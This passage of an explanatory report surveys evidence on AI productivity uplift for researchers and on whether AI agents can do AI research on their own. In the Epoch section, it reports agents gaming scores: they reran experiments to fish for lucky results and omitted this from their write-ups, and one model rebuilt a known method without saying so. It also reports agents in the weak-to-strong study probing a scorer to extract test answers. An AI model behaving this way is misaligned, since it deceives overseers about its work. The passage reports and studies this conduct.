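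Even when the error stays within a limit, a model can still get worse. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, image models' errors rose slowly even when data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and suggests that they may need fresh real data in each generation. Researchers disagree partly because some count any lasting loss as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for errors that keep growing.

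These experiments also leave out the filters. Shumailov and colleagues trained on whatever the previous model wrote, as if the developers in the maths example had kept all sixteen attempts. A check adds information from outside the model, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) showed mathematically, again for a linear model, that training on checked synthetic data can improve a model instead of degrading it. The result depends on how selective the checker is and on its biases. For instance, a judge that marks down unusual answers would remove rare knowledge from the data even if the model had written it correctly.

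Unlabelled model-written text on the web is harder to handle because the developer didn't commission it and may not know that a model wrote it. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of V4's web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. It also deliberately trained V4 on the outputs of its own specialist models.

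## Do the tools make researchers faster, and by how much?

AI tools save researchers a lot of time on some tasks, but it is hard to say how much this increases their research output. The most careful trials tested older tools on ordinary software projects, while the figures from inside AI labs are mostly staff estimates and counts of code. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because they are measures of different things.

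### Time, output and value

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day planning experiments and four writing code. A coding agent halves the coding time, so the same work now takes six hours. She spends the other two having the agent build an interactive dashboard for her results, which would have taken her twenty hours by hand.

She does her old work 1.33 times as fast. But everything she did today would have taken 28 hours without AI, so she could also say she is 3.5 times as fast. If she used to write 200 lines of code a day and the dashboard adds 1,000, her code output has risen sixfold, but the value of her work has risen much less. If the dashboard helps her project as much as three hours of her old work would have, she has done eleven hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 38%. If she built it mainly for fun and it is worth only half an hour of her old work, the gain is 6%.

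Researchers call such gains uplift, meaning how much more a person produces with AI help than without it. In May, METR (2026) set out how three kinds of uplift are related:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Old tasks are those she would do without AI, and new tasks are those she chooses once she has it. In the model, the value of her work rises by at least as much as her speed on old tasks, because she can also move time to work that AI has made faster. The speedup on new tasks is higher still, because a dashboard that would have taken twenty hours without AI counts as twenty hours saved, even though she would never have spent that long on it. These results may not hold for people who misjudge how much AI helps or who choose tasks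 for fun.

The three measures differ more as the tools improve. In another of METR's examples, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five without AI, and AI cuts the code change to one hour. An engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on each goes from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by 124%, from 1.79 to 4. Uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new tasks, and she makes five times as many code changes. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people do only because AI has made it quick.

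### The 2025 trial

METR's first trial came close to measuring the time saved on fixed tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job.

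Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

with an adjustment because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. S came out at +19%, so the developers were slower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

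Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so what they misjudged was mostly the effect of AI.

Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output, and slightly more sitting idle. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their code very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects and were unreliable, so the developers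 accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. The finding is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, since these developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points on work they had just finished.

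### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Taken at face value, both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

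METR believes both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty without it.

If developers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, the results can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and twenty without. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

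METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR thinks these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the people who stayed away may have been the ones AI helps most.

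An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Including more such tasks would therefore have raised the average, though nobody knows by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably.

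METR also tried an easier method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts from January and had a language model estimate how long the tasks would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then compared those estimates with the time seven of its staff had spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures measure uplift on new tasks, and only on those for which people chose to use Claude Code, so they will usually exceed the gain in value.

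### Trials inside large companies

In trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, Cui and colleagues gave only some of them access to GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, so nobody had to switch between working with and without it. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code saw little or none. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a rise in weekly pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

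For agents, the best evidence from a large company is more recent but not randomised. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It compared the number of pull requests merged by engineers who used either agent in the second week of January with an estimate of how many they would have merged without it, based on colleagues who used neither. The engineers merged 24% more than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. Repeating the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 showed no effect, as expected.

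Early adopters might still have been starting busier projects in January. To reduce this problem, Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on at least five. But people use a coding agent more when they have a lot of coding to do, so the agent's help probably didn't cause all of the increase.

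Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools. It is also a gain in merged pull requests, which an engineer can increase by making each one smaller. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they work for a company that sells one of the two agents.

### What Anthropic's staff say

The 132 engineers and researchers in Anthropic's August 2025 survey used Claude for about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it for 28% of their work and it had made them 20% more productive. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude, or about a sixth of all their work, wouldn't otherwise have happened. This extra work included dashboards, additional documentation and small repairs that people had put off.

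Anthropic compared the 50% with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer after its engineering staff adopted Claude Code. The numbers are similar, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, points out that such counts measure the volume of output, not productivity in the strict sense. Some employees spent more time on tasks with Claude, usually because they had to clean up its code. The survey wasn't anonymous, so employees may have been reluctant to tell the company that its product didn't help them.

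By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI, which should exclude many Cadillac tasks. Anthropic found large gains plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

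Anthropic also publishes staff estimates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than twenty people estimated how much it increased their output. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in their work, but the question was vague, so some of them were probably estimating different things. The Opus 4.7 system card later gave more detail about how Anthropic ran the Mythos poll.

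Under a strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This would be worth more than having four times as many employees, because the larger staff would have to coordinate with one another. The analysis's low-confidence guess was that the tools actually made staff about 1.55 times as productive.

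A larger METR survey suggests that question wording explains part of the gap. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big labs, about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One of the value questions was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. If Anthropic's employees were thinking of speed when they answered, a fourfold median could correspond to a much smaller gain in value.

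Even the lower numbers could be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

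### METR's review of a survey of sixteen

Surveys can also understate what AI can do. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

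METR considered the small sample of sixteen people a minor problem. It was more concerned that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Given its trial results, METR also doubted that people could give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work, especially about how much more a model they had barely used might do with better tools.

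Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. The table with the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

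METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended that the survey use a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. A larger sample alone wouldn't be enough. The March poll had eight times as many respondents, but if most people overestimate their own speed, asking more of them measures their beliefs more precisely without correcting the error.

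### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. The increase had been 2.5-fold at the end of 2025 and 5.8-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. For example, 1,000 lines for a researcher's dashboard count as much as 1,000 lines that fix a training run. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was predicted to take, although they took longer to finish.

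In a July note, Kwa (2026) argued that eight times as much code still suggests an uplift above 2. His simplest model assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, with each weighted by its share of her time before AI. If code increases by a factor M, coding took up a share β of her time, and AI doesn't help with anything else, her uplift is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. This accounts for code being only part of research, but it assumes that the new code is as useful as the old.

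The result barely depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding, perhaps 17% instead of half, and the tools would have to make coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. That would free enough time for other work that the uplift would still be 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend 95% of their time on it, and making coding only 4.2 times as fast would produce the same amount of code, for an uplift of 3.07.

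The share of time spent on coding matters more. Kwa asked various people what share seemed reasonable and chose one half, roughly the median of their answers, but he is quite unsure about it. If coding took only a third of the time, the same formula would give an uplift of exactly 2.

He also considered why the new code might be worth less than the old. AI may speed up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, or use more lines to do the same thing. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. Nate Rush, who helped lead METR's first trial, took these problems more seriously. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave around 2.5 times as much useful code as before. Under Kwa's simple formula, that gives an uplift of 1.6.

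| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| New code is as useful as old code | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code much less | 2.3–2.7 |
| The same, and AI code is also 1.83 times as long | 1.8–2.1 |
| Only about 2.5 times as much real code | 1.6 |

Kwa's central guess is 2.5. All of these figures leave out help with reading, analysis or writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8 estimate would rise to 3.2 and the 1.6 estimate to 1.8. Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Even an uplift of 2.8 is compatible with that statement, because progress also depends on computing power.

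### A plausible range for late 2026

This evidence best fits an uplift in value of between 1.5 and 3 for research staff at the leading labs. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 and Kwa's figure of 2.5 both date from the spring or summer. Claude took over a larger share of Anthropic's work between February and August, so the true uplift has probably risen since. An uplift above 3 is possible, but it is supported mainly by self-reports, and no controlled trial has tested the labs' current agents on the labs' own research. The range doesn't necessarily apply to every company that buys the same tools. At Microsoft, agents increased the number of merged pull requests by about a quarter, and their total value may have risen by less.

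The gains are largest for code that is tedious to write but easy to check, and for finding faults in unfamiliar systems, such as the debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs. Experts on large projects they know well probably gain less, since they already write good code quickly and know things about the project that nobody has written down. In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported their smallest gains in design and planning. A researcher whose main job is deciding which experiments to run may therefore gain much less than the average for her lab, even if an agent writes all her code.

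## Can AI systems do AI research on their own yet?

AI systems can do some AI research on their own, mostly where people have chosen the problem and a computer can score the answer. In 2026, researchers gave agents an open question and asked for a publishable paper. The agents managed all the engineering but failed at the research. A system's performance depends largely on how much it has to decide for itself.

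### A fixed goal and a fixed score

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

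The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with, so it doesn't mean that Claude could train its successor 52 times as fast. Suppose the original program takes 52 minutes and Claude gets it down to one. If an engineer had already cut it to two minutes, Claude's final program would count as only a twofold speedup. Engineers at the big labs have already tuned the code for their large training runs, so Claude would have much less room to speed it up. Anthropic gives more weight to the comparison between models, since every model starts from the same code. The comparison with people is rougher, because we don't know how much a skilled researcher would speed up the code in a week.

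Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a small public version of this loop, called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor, runs a short experiment, checks the score and repeats. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's view that a swarm of agents can "autoresearch" any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, if necessary by testing on a smaller network first. A program's speed is such a metric, but the value of a research question is hard to evaluate this way.

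Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a much larger test with the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a set level of prediction error in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs by 18 models, some of which lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600 steps, and Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so it closed

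(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and the older GPT-5.5 only 8%. These are each model's best results, usually from at least three attempts, so a typical attempt did worse.

None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Nearly all of them found the same good ideas, which resembled published ones, and the large differences between agents came from how they experimented. Training the same recipe twice gives slightly different results, so a small gain or loss may be due to chance. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas once other parts of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

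Agents had already beaten people in this contest once. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990. By August the human record was 2,600, so the agents had not found all the possible improvements in May.

### A fixed problem and a free choice of method

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a project in which Claude agents had to find their own method for training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the performance gap recovered, the measure from OpenAI's 2023 study. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task on which the strong models in that study had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

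Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each worked in its own environment and posted its findings on a shared forum.

One of the agents' methods, "overlap density", recovered 75% of the gap. The strong model represents every training example internally as a list of numbers, and similar examples have similar lists. If the weak model gives an example the same label as most examples with similar lists, that label is more likely to be right. The method combined this with three other signs of a good label and trained the strong model on the best-scoring half of the examples. Wen and colleagues describe the idea as "alien", though they could understand it.

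The comparison with the two researchers is somewhat unfair, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best. They also worked out the correct answers to some test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and concluded that methods invented by agents need testing on entirely new data.

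Wen and colleagues' own tests on new data gave mixed results. The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another worked only on maths. They then used the company's production training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they hadn't found a good enough way to extract Sonnet's own preferences, so a better attempt might still succeed.

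People also set the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. But more detailed guidance didn't help. In earlier trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could start with a quick, small experiment to see whether an idea made sense.

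### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that fails its tests gets a low score, from which the model learns little about what went wrong. SDPO also uses feedback such as the error message. The model reconsiders its attempt with the message in view, and is then trained to match the resulting better-informed predictions without seeing the message.

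Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and no internet access. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

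Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Both write-ups also gave long explanations of mechanisms that did very little. A lab that delegated this work would have needed someone to check every result, which would use up part of the time saved.

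By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only problem.

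Epoch's standard is demanding because it compares the models with a human project that worked. Many researchers could use 3,000 processor hours and find nothing worth publishing. The test is also based on only one method, so it doesn't measure how often a model would invent something useful if it tried a hundred different problems. Still, the result is strong evidence that a lab can't simply ask one of these models for a better training method and expect to get it.

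OpenAI's experience with the same model is compatible with this. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. Post-training is the work that follows pretraining, and an agent can do it well with methods people have already invented.

### Writing papers on open questions

Several systems now carry a project from the first idea to a finished paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems whose work passed peer review by reviewers who didn't know it came from an AI system. The company Sakana had its AI Scientist-v2 write three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people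 helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

A paper's acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that the research is good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If each paper has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of having at least one accepted.

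Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked people who already knew the questions well to grade the agents' work. They took one central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the human results online. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for graphics processors. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

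One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving an unfamiliar kind of data. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and collected reviews by email. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

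Things went wrong when those ideas didn't work immediately. The agent with the tables question tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours and dropped them all after small experiments. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

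The AI reviewer in the agents' setup rejected every draft it saw, often for the reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which examined other paper-writing agents, likewise concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. It also warned against trusting an AI reviewer by itself. Kirgis and colleagues saw this problem in their own agents, which put too much weight on the most lenient of several AI reviewers, one that had recommended accepting some early drafts.

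To check that the software around the model hadn't caused the faults, Kirgis and colleagues gave the tables question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent. Sol clearly improved on Opus in one way. It found real data that had changed over time or between settings, while Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes. But Sol spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly or write the paper. Its result had much the same faults as Opus's.

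The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Neither bias seems large enough to explain scores this low, particularly since the AI reviewer in the setup didn't recommend accepting the papers either. A more serious weakness is that the study covered only two questions, which is enough to show that agents fail at some open-ended research, but not to estimate how often they would succeed across a whole lab's projects.

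Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, unlike the agents in Epoch's test. This may be because agents can honestly report a failure in a paper, whereas Epoch had asked its agents for a better score. Agents in a lab that rewards them for improving a number may behave more like Epoch's.

Models have improved since the summer, but they still fell short in tests from November. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that none of the five models tested met the target on a set of 25 machine learning research challenges, with twelve hours for each challenge. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two newest leading ones, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch doesn't build frontier models, so this is only indirect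 evidence about work at the labs.

### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a question. In the maths experiment, for example, the researcher had to decide whether to believe a suspiciously large gap or check the data first. Anthropic tested Claude on decisions of about this size. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating problems such as a training run that kept crashing.

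Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before the session got back on track. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had raised this to 64%.

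This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, since the test used only moments when a researcher had chosen badly. Similarly, if someone collected a chess player's blunders and asked an equally good player what to play instead, the second player would usually suggest something better.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. Here the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a share *w* of all decisions were like the bad ones and the rest were like the strong ones, the model would win in a share of

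0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of them. With one bad decision in five, that comes to 29%. The model would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. This is a crude estimate, because most real decisions probably lie somewhere between the two groups, but it shows how little the 64% can tell us by itself.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so Claude has probably improved, but we can't be sure by how much. The judge was also a Claude model. It evidently doesn't choose Claude's suggestions every time, or the models would have done better against the strong moves, but it may still have a milder bias towards them.

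A model with worse judgement than a researcher could still give her useful second opinions, but only if she recognises when its suggestion is better than her own plan. That is hardest when she is about to make a mistake, since she presumably thinks her plan is good.

### Will models acquire research taste?

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in research taste, including knowing when to abandon an approach. Its staff say much the same, and one wrote that people are better at "seeing the bigger picture". There is less agreement about whether this advantage will last.

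Research taste is hard to train, partly because reinforcement learning needs a grader. A grader can measure a program's speed within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Experts often disagree even about finished papers, as the NeurIPS committees did. There are also few written examples of good judgement to learn from, because researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the dead ends. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power may never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case the field would need a new idea.

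The other view is that taste is another skill that models lack for now but will acquire. Anthropic points out that models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny or work out what another person was thinking, and later learned to do both. The shortage of examples may also be temporary, because agents leave a record of every experiment, including the failures, and Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on these records.

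Developers might also be closer than they seem to having an automated grader for research. In the shadow evaluations, an AI reviewer found many of the flaws that the agents writing the papers failed to fix. If such a reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues gave it only bad papers, so they couldn't tell whether it recognised good work or would have rejected any paper. Testing the same reviewer on a mix of strong and weak papers would help settle this.

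Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste if they can try enough different directions and keep whatever works. This makes sense for their problem, where a training run took less than two hours and a computer scored the result, but much less sense for a change that researchers can only test properly in a very large training run, because even a rich lab can't afford many of those. The agents in their study also explored a wide range of ideas only after people had assigned them different directions.

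Models seem to be acquiring some parts of taste much faster than others. In the speedrun, the best agents knew when to distrust a noisy result and when to return to a rejected idea, skills that people usually count as taste. They could practise these skills because each experiment soon gave them a score. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide whether a whole project was worth continuing, and no test has yet shown a model doing this well. These failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because they come from a handful of runs with models that their developers have already replaced.

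Labs may not need to wait for models to acquire the rest. Anthropic argues that major ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at much of that. Kirgis and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much of frontier development is such work and how much depends on open-ended research.

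## What faults can pass from one generation to the next?

A new model can inherit bugs from code an older model wrote, and habits from text an older model wrote or graded. The faults developers have traced so far look like accidents. The larger worry is that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could deliberately shape its successor.

### More code than people can read

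An agent might write a filter that removes near-duplicate pages from the training text but also mistakes tables with similar headings for duplicates and deletes most of them. The filter runs without crashing, and the next model is slightly worse at reading tables. The team attributes this to something else and keeps the filter for the model after that. The effect resembles model collapse, except that a careful reader could have found the cause in a few lines of code.

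Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. One employee described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic's automated reviewer does part of the code review. In the retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. People had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer helps, but not enough to offset the growth in code. If engineers merge eight times as much code with as many bugs per line, and the reviewer catches a third of the bugs that used to get through, about 5.3 times as many bugs still get through (8 × 2/3). The one-third figure also means little without the number of false alarms, which Anthropic doesn't report, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs.

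Anthropic's engineers wrote the code in that test, so it doesn't measure how well Claude finds Claude's own mistakes. A second check helps most if it misses different things from the first. Say an agent catches half of its bugs before submitting its code, and a reviewer can also catch half. A quarter of the bugs get through if the two miss bugs independently, but half get through if the reviewer is a copy of the agent and misses exactly the same ones.

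Copies of a model don't always miss the same faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a team of agents that all ran the same model, and the agent reviewing code approved only 1 of 172 programs that cheated on a test. But code that looks for a specific test input and returns the expected answer is fairly easy to recognise. The fault in the filter that deletes tables is harder to recognise, because a copy of the agent that wrote the filter may not think of tables either.

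### The goblins in GPT-5.5

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. When staff looked into its verbal habits, they found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. One of the reward signals used to train this personality unintentionally gave higher scores to answers with creatures in their metaphors. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers.

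The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time staff found the cause with Codex's help. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

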